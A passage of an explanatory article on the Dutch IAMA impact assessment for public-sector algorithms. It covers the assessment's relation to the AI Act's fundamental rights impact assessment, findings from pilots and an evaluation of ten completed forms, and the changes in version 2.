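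We can't conclude that the IAMA led to Article 27. The plan for an assessment already existed when Schäfer and Muis spoke, and ECNL had called for one in the AI Act in April 2022. The close match in the table is weak evidence of influence, because Gerards and colleagues revised the questions to fit Article 27 after the Act was final. If the negotiators used the IAMA as a model, they left out its most distinctive part.

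### Where the IAMA goes further

*AI in the public sector*, an article by the Dutch legal consultancy ICTRecht, notes that the IAMA, unlike the FRIA, also covers algorithms that are not AI. For AI in a lower risk class, Gerards and colleagues recommend considering an IAMA if there is a reasonable chance that the system affects fundamental rights.

An IAMA also ends with advice for or against using the algorithm, whereas a FRIA can end with a description of the risks and the planned response. This is the more important difference for a public body deciding whether to use an algorithm at all.

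*Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments in the EU's AI Act*, a paper in the European Journal of Law and Technology, argues that a supplier would have no case under EU law if a municipality applied stricter tests than the AI Act and then decided not to buy the supplier's product. The Act fully harmonises the duties of providers so that they can sell the same system throughout the EU. But according to the paper, Article 27 sets only a minimum for public bodies, which remain free to examine fundamental rights more thoroughly or to decide against using AI. On this reading, a municipality can reject a system because of a negative IAMA even if the system meets every requirement in the Act.

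### What a completed IAMA leaves to be done

An organisation that has completed version 2 still has several other duties under EU law, including a DPIA where privacy law requires one. Since the omnibus, Article 27 has explicitly allowed the organisation to refer to relevant sections of the DPIA in the FRIA, or to copy them into it.

The organisation must also establish its role under the AI Act. A municipality that buys a model and follows the instructions is a deployer. Gerards and colleagues warn that if it uses the model for something the instructions do not cover, it also takes on the provider's responsibilities, including the duty to show that the model works well enough. A municipality that builds its own model may be both provider and deployer from the start. As part of the IAMA, the team is asked to record these roles and check the Act's other requirements, but completing the questionnaire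 does not fulfil those requirements.

The IAMA also does not supply the data needed to test for discrimination. To find out whether the 380 wrongly flagged households disproportionately have a migration background, the municipality may need information about people's origin, which privacy law normally forbids it to process. The omnibus lets deployers use such data if this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias in an AI system, other data would not be enough, and they delete the data afterwards. This exception does not require anyone to do the test, and it does not cover algorithms that are not AI.

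The organisation has to update its FRIA if it considers that one of the six elements has changed, for example because the municipality starts running the model every month. In similar cases it may rely on an earlier FRIA or on an assessment by the provider. This saves work, but a provider will rarely know what a particular municipality does after a flag. Gerards and colleagues do not require organisations that completed version 1 to redo it, but that does not exempt these organisations from Article 27 if they start using a high-risk system after the new date.

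Finally, the organisation must notify the market surveillance authority, the national supervisor for AI systems, of the results. Article 27 does not require it to wait for approval or to publish the assessment, although in 2022 the Tweede Kamer wanted publication to be mandatory. ICTRecht describes the FRIA as free of any fixed form, which is true of the assessment itself. But the notification must include a completed template from the AI Office, the European Commission's body for carrying out the AI Act, and a finished IAMA cannot replace that template.

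The Ministry of the Interior and Kingdom Relations wrote in its 2026 annex that the AI Office was still developing this template and would probably finish it around the middle of the year. In July the omnibus added a requirement that the template let deployers refer to their DPIA or include parts of it. It is unclear whether the AI Office has since finished the template. The ministry wants to combine it with the planned online form for the IAMA where possible, so that a public body can use the same answers to prepare its own advice and the notification to the supervisor.

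## What happens when public bodies use it?

People who take part in an IAMA usually find the discussion worthwhile, even if they expected little from it. The quality of the completed forms varies much more. In February 2026 a consultancy judged four of ten forms to be high quality, while the other six contained many incomplete or irrelevant answers. That study and an earlier report on fifteen pilots both examined version 1 of the IAMA.

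### Who uses it

There is no reliable count of completed IAMAs. The Algorithm Register reached its 1,000th algorithm in July 2025, according to Digital Government, but an organisation can register an algorithm without doing an IAMA, or do an IAMA without publishing it.

*FRAIA in action* (Straatman, Muis and colleagues, 2024) reports that Amsterdam, Rotterdam, the tax authority and the National Office for Identity Data tried out a draft of the IAMA in early 2021. Known users of the finished version include Rotterdam, the judiciary and the benefits service, the branch of the tax authority at the centre of the childcare scandal.

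Recruitment for the two studies suggests that use is still limited. The ministry first invited only municipalities to the pilots. It received too few applications, so it opened the pilots to other bodies, but still had trouble filling the places. For the later study it wrote to dozens of organisations, and five supplied documents. Some of the others may have had IAMAs they did not want to share.

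There is also confusion about what the IAMA is for. In *Informatie- en communicatietechnologie (ICT)*, a letter to parliament, the Ministry of Economic Affairs (2025) wrote that its core department would have to carry out an IAMA to sort its algorithms into the register's categories. But a department should first work out whether an algorithm is impactful, which takes far less time, and then decide whether it needs an IAMA.

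In a 2025 letter to the Tweede Kamer, the government partly credited the IAMA for public bodies' growing awareness of responsible algorithm use. This is plausible but hard to measure, because nobody knows how many public bodies have carried out an IAMA.

### The fifteen pilots

The ministry hired Utrecht University and Rijks ICT Gilde, a pool of government technology specialists, to guide organisations through an IAMA in the pilots. Eight of the fifteen pilots were in municipalities: two in The Hague and one each in Almere, Assen, Enschede, Haarlem, Den Bosch and Veenendaal. The others included pilots at two provinces, the tax authority, the military police and the Education Inspectorate. One, at the non-profit Open State Foundation, was unfinished when the report appeared in June 2024.

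The standard format was five hours, usually spread over two or three days, with a short interview beforehand and an evaluation afterwards. In the university's pilots, one supervisor led the discussion while another took notes. The algorithms ranged from hand-written rules to machine learning, and almost all the organisations had already built their algorithm or were using it.

Straatman and colleagues write that sceptical participants "were always positively surprised afterwards". These participants appreciated the different perspectives and wanted to hear how colleagues in other roles had made their decisions. Some teams found no infringement of a fundamental right, but found ethical problems serious enough that they had to go back to the people responsible.

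Participants also complained that the process took a lot of time and that it was hard to get everyone into one room. They found some questions irrelevant and others ambiguous, and often could not tell when an answer was good enough. Five hours was plenty for some teams but too short for others. Rijks ICT Gilde noticed that groups often had time to discuss data quality only in the abstract, when someone needed to investigate it. The university thought the organisation should carry out such investigations itself, and that the sessions could prompt it to start them.

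Group size also affected the sessions, which had between three and twenty participants. In some large groups, only a few people spoke. Groups with only the essential staff had nobody to ask critical questions. Outside developers helped explain the technology, but several said they would have to charge their client for the hours.

The report ends with seven groups of recommendations. Before starting, an organisation should decide what the IAMA is for and whether the algorithm is risky enough to need one, ideally using a short preliminary scan, which the government would have to develop. The sessions should take place in person with four to eight people, and the supervisor should have no stake in the project. A shared pool of supervisors could help small municipalities, which will rarely need a supervisor. Straatman and colleagues also recommend clearer questions, integration with the DPIA,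 regular updates of completed forms, more exchange between organisations and alignment with the AI Act.

The praise in this report may be exaggerated. Utrecht University wrote the IAMA, Rijks ICT Gilde is part of the ministry that commissioned it, and participants gave their feedback to the organisations that had guided them. Straatman and colleagues acknowledge that the participants were volunteers who chose their own cases, which made them less likely to submit a very risky or controversial algorithm. The complaints are more convincing because Straatman and colleagues had little reason to exaggerate them.

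In the journal article *Responsible AI Innovation in the Public Sector* (2025), Muis, Kamphorst and Straatman also draw on fifteen IAMAs that they helped to guide. These are apparently the same fifteen, so the article is not a second, independent test. It offers advice to practitioners and calls for an informal community of users.

### Ten completed forms

The university normally did not have access to the completed forms. Blijden, Smeets and van der Reijt (2026), of the consultancy Hooghiemstra & Partners, examined ten completed forms in an evaluation for the ministry. Five public bodies provided the forms, which covered systems ranging from simple decision trees to generative AI. Each form had 57 questions, for a total of 570 answers.

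The evaluators rated an answer complete if it covered every element of the question and a reader could follow the reasoning. They rated it sufficient if it mentioned the main elements but hardly explained them, and incomplete if it was missing, irrelevant or too vague. They used "other" mostly for answers that were unreadable because the text boxes in some PDF files no longer scrolled.

| Part of version 1 | Complete | Sufficient | Incomplete | Other |
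|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Why | 54% | 14% | 27% | 5% |
| 2. What | 37% | 18% | 39% | 7% |
| 3. How | 57% | 19% | 18% | 6% |
| 4. Fundamental rights | 46% | 11% | 35% | 7% |

This comes to about 170 incomplete answers, more than half of them in part 2. The gaps in part 4 are fewer but more damaging, because a team that has not established which rights the algorithm affects, and how seriously, cannot weigh those effects against the algorithm's benefits.

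The forms differed greatly in quality. In the four good ones, the teams linked each right to specific laws and looked at the algorithm from the perspective of the people affected. They supported their claims about effectiveness with evidence and considered alternatives, including some without technology. The other six consisted mostly of short answers in keywords.

The time needed varied just as much, from one week to a year and a half. It depended on how complex the case was and how hard it was to bring people from different departments together.

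Blijden and colleagues warn against generalising from ten forms. The organisations volunteered, perhaps because they trusted the quality of their work, in which case the average IAMA may well be worse. The evaluators also checked only whether the answers matched the questions and were consistent with each other, not whether they were true, so a well-argued but inaccurate description of a model could still count as complete.

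### What went wrong

In three of the ten forms, the evaluators could not tell what problem the algorithm was supposed to solve. The later questions are almost impossible to answer when the problem is unclear. If the municipality in the earlier example wrote only that it wanted to use its data better, nobody could judge whether the model was effective or whether a simpler application form would be enough.

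The necessity test was the weakest point of part 4, mainly because teams had not examined alternatives or safeguards. Some teams also argued that an algorithm was effective simply because it improved on the old way of working, which proves little if the old way was bad.

Many teams confused bias with poor data quality. When asked about bias or whether the data were representative, they described how accurate the data were. But accurate data can still be biased. For example, a municipality could have the correct postcode for every household, and those postcodes could still be a proxy for origin.

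Other answers described a procedure instead of a result. For instance, teams wrote down who assesses the quality of the data, but not what the assessment found. Several teams answered "heel open" (very open) when asked how open they could be about the algorithm. Some planned to inform the public by publishing the algorithm in the Algorithm Register, where few of the people it affects are likely to look.

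Teams also tended to describe effects on their own organisation when asked about citizens. In the sessions on part 4, participants often argued from their own position, and the conversation sometimes moved quickly to the rights the algorithm would support.

Most of the five organisations had no human rights lawyer, and only one could afford to hire a specialist. Four had appointed someone to guide the process, but these people mostly kept the sessions on track and did not advise on the law.

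The same organisations did much better on privacy. The six privacy assessments (DPIAs) they supplied were all reasonable to excellent, and a thorough one could accompany a hastily completed IAMA. Staff know privacy law better, and they can consult guidance from the data protection authority. The difference suggests that public bodies can complete a demanding form when they know what a good answer looks like. The legal duty to do a DPIA may also have made them take it more seriously.

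Even so, all five organisations valued the IAMA. They told the evaluators that it had started an ethical discussion that had hardly taken place before, and two were recruiting a data ethicist. Blijden and colleagues conclude that a poorly completed form can follow a careful discussion, and that a single specialist can produce an excellent one in an organisation that otherwise gives the subject little thought. This is a fair point, but a citizen or judge who later wants to know why the organisation chose the algorithm will have only the form.

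It is also unclear how often an IAMA stops a project. Blijden and colleagues planned to ask the organisations whether they had ever decided against an algorithm because of an IAMA, but they do not report the answers.

### The main criticisms

These criticisms come mostly from users, by way of studies that the ministry paid for.

An organisation that wants to use an algorithm decides for itself whether its answers to the IAMA's questions are good enough and whether it is violating anyone's rights. Some users found this arbitrary. Straatman and colleagues would reply that the IAMA exists to help people discuss an algorithm and cannot certify it. They say it is not enough for accountability, and that a positive outcome does not automatically mean the organisation should go ahead. But in version 2, Gerards and colleagues themselves suggest using the completed form to account for decisions.

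In its *Beleidsreactie onderzoek geautomatiseerde risicoselectie*, the Ministry of the Interior and Kingdom Relations (2026) says that the data protection authority and the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights can act on complaints about discrimination. By the time someone complains, the algorithm may already have done harm. Outsiders could object earlier if organisations published their IAMAs, as the campaign group ECNL demanded in 2022. Blijden and colleagues found that organisations were very reluctant to share them, partly because some contain confidential information. They propose publishing edited examples, with the organisations deciding which facts to change.

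Citizens have little say in most assessments. Some organisations told the evaluators that they did not know how to involve citizens, and some in the pilots questioned what a citizens' panel would add. Convening a panel for every minor algorithm would be excessive. But for a model that selects benefit recipients, the team could talk to a few recipients with little effort and learn what it is like to receive an unexpected call from the municipality.

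Many organisations start the assessment too late. People who assessed an algorithm already in use described the work as "achterstallig onderhoud" (overdue maintenance), because they had not helped to build the algorithm and could no longer change much. But algorithms already in use also affect people, so a late assessment is better than none. One outside developer in the pilots noted that very early in a project, too much is still unclear to answer the questions properly. The most practical solution is to start early and update the answers as the project develops, as Straatman and colleagues recommend.

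The overlap with the DPIA annoyed users in both studies because they had to give nearly the same information twice, in slightly different forms. Several organisations did not know about the ministry's guide to doing both assessments together. Some wanted to merge the two, while others preferred to keep them separate. A single form would save work, but these organisations knew privacy law much better than the law on other rights, so the other rights could become an afterthought.

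Finally, users did not know what counted as a good answer. Open questions cannot have an answer key, and a fixed standard could encourage teams to copy approved phrases. Blijden and colleagues therefore recommend guidelines and sample answers for subjects such as bias and fields such as fraud or education. There has been progress on bias. Digital Government reported in July 2026 that organisations could now use NTA 8047, a Dutch technical agreement on testing profiling algorithms for bias and discrimination.

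### Does version 2 solve these problems?

Version 2 of the IAMA came out ten days before the final evaluation report, after the evaluators had finished their draft. The new version could draw on the pilots, but the evaluation does not cover it.

Users had asked for fewer questions, but version 2 has 68 numbered questions before the closing part, up from 57. A team can skip three or four of these, depending on whether it uses a trained model or hand-written rules, and another nine if existing law settles the matter. Skipping both sets leaves 55 or 56, only one or two fewer than in version 1. The comparison is a little unfair to version 2, because version 1 made the team repeat the seven questions of part 4 for every right. A team with four rights to consider had to give 78 answers in total.

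| Part | Questions in version 1 | Questions in version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Why | 8 | 9 |
| 2. What | 23 | 18 |
| 3. How | 19 | 25 |
| 4. Fundamental rights | 7 | 16 |
| Total | 57 | 68 |

Blijden and colleagues wanted less repetition in parts 2 and 3 and more attention to part 4. Part 2 is now shorter and part 4 longer, but part 3 has grown. The extra questions in part 4 are partly an improvement, because they break a difficult legal judgement into smaller steps.

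Several other features of version 2 should help:

- Icons mark the questions that correspond to the FRIA, which goes some way towards the alignment with the AI Act that Straatman and colleagues wanted.
- Part 3 has questions about which people the algorithm affects, what harm it may do them and how they can have a say.
- The closing part includes a list of action points, which pilot participants had missed.
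- It is now clear that the advice goes to a responsible manager or politician. Some users of version 1 did not know whom the document was for.

The necessity test is stricter in one way, because a team must stop if using the algorithm is unreasonable given the alternatives. But a team can skip this test, along with eight other questions, when the law seems to settle the matter. A team without a good lawyer could easily reach that conclusion too soon. Part 5 would then be the only remaining place where the team has to consider whether the organisation needs the algorithm.

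Part 4 still depends on a lawyer who can research fundamental rights, and most of the organisations in the evaluation did not have one. Version 2 also has no preliminary scan, only a definition of the algorithms it is meant for.

The text also contains a few errors, which won't help users who already found the questions confusing. The question about harm to affected people refers the team back to its list of public values that the algorithm benefits, and the question about positive effects refers it to the list of values the algorithm harms. In the instructions for part 4, Gerards and colleagues name section 4.6 as one of the most important, but part 4 ends at 4.5.

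### What support the ministry plans

In its letter of 12 June 2026, the Ministry of the Interior and Kingdom Relations said it was working on the IAMA and several related instruments, including a test for discrimination in public services. It will look at how they fit together and merge them where possible. It also wants to help public bodies share knowledge about risk selection. It planned another session with the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights in 2026 on testing risk profiles for discrimination. The session could supply some of the missing legal expertise, though it covers only one of the rights in the IAMA.

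The government sent the evaluation to the Tweede Kamer on 10 July 2026 as one of ten annexes to a letter on digital policy, the Ministry of Economic Affairs and Climate's *Brief moties, toezeggingen en rapporten digitalisering* (2026). A state secretary from the Ministry of the Interior also signed the letter, which has one paragraph about the evaluation. The two state secretaries acknowledged that the depth of the assessments varied greatly and called the findings very valuable, especially with the European duty to carry out a FRIA approaching, but announced no specific measures in response. Neither letter mentions a preliminary scan or guidelines for answering the questions, although users had asked for both since the pilots.
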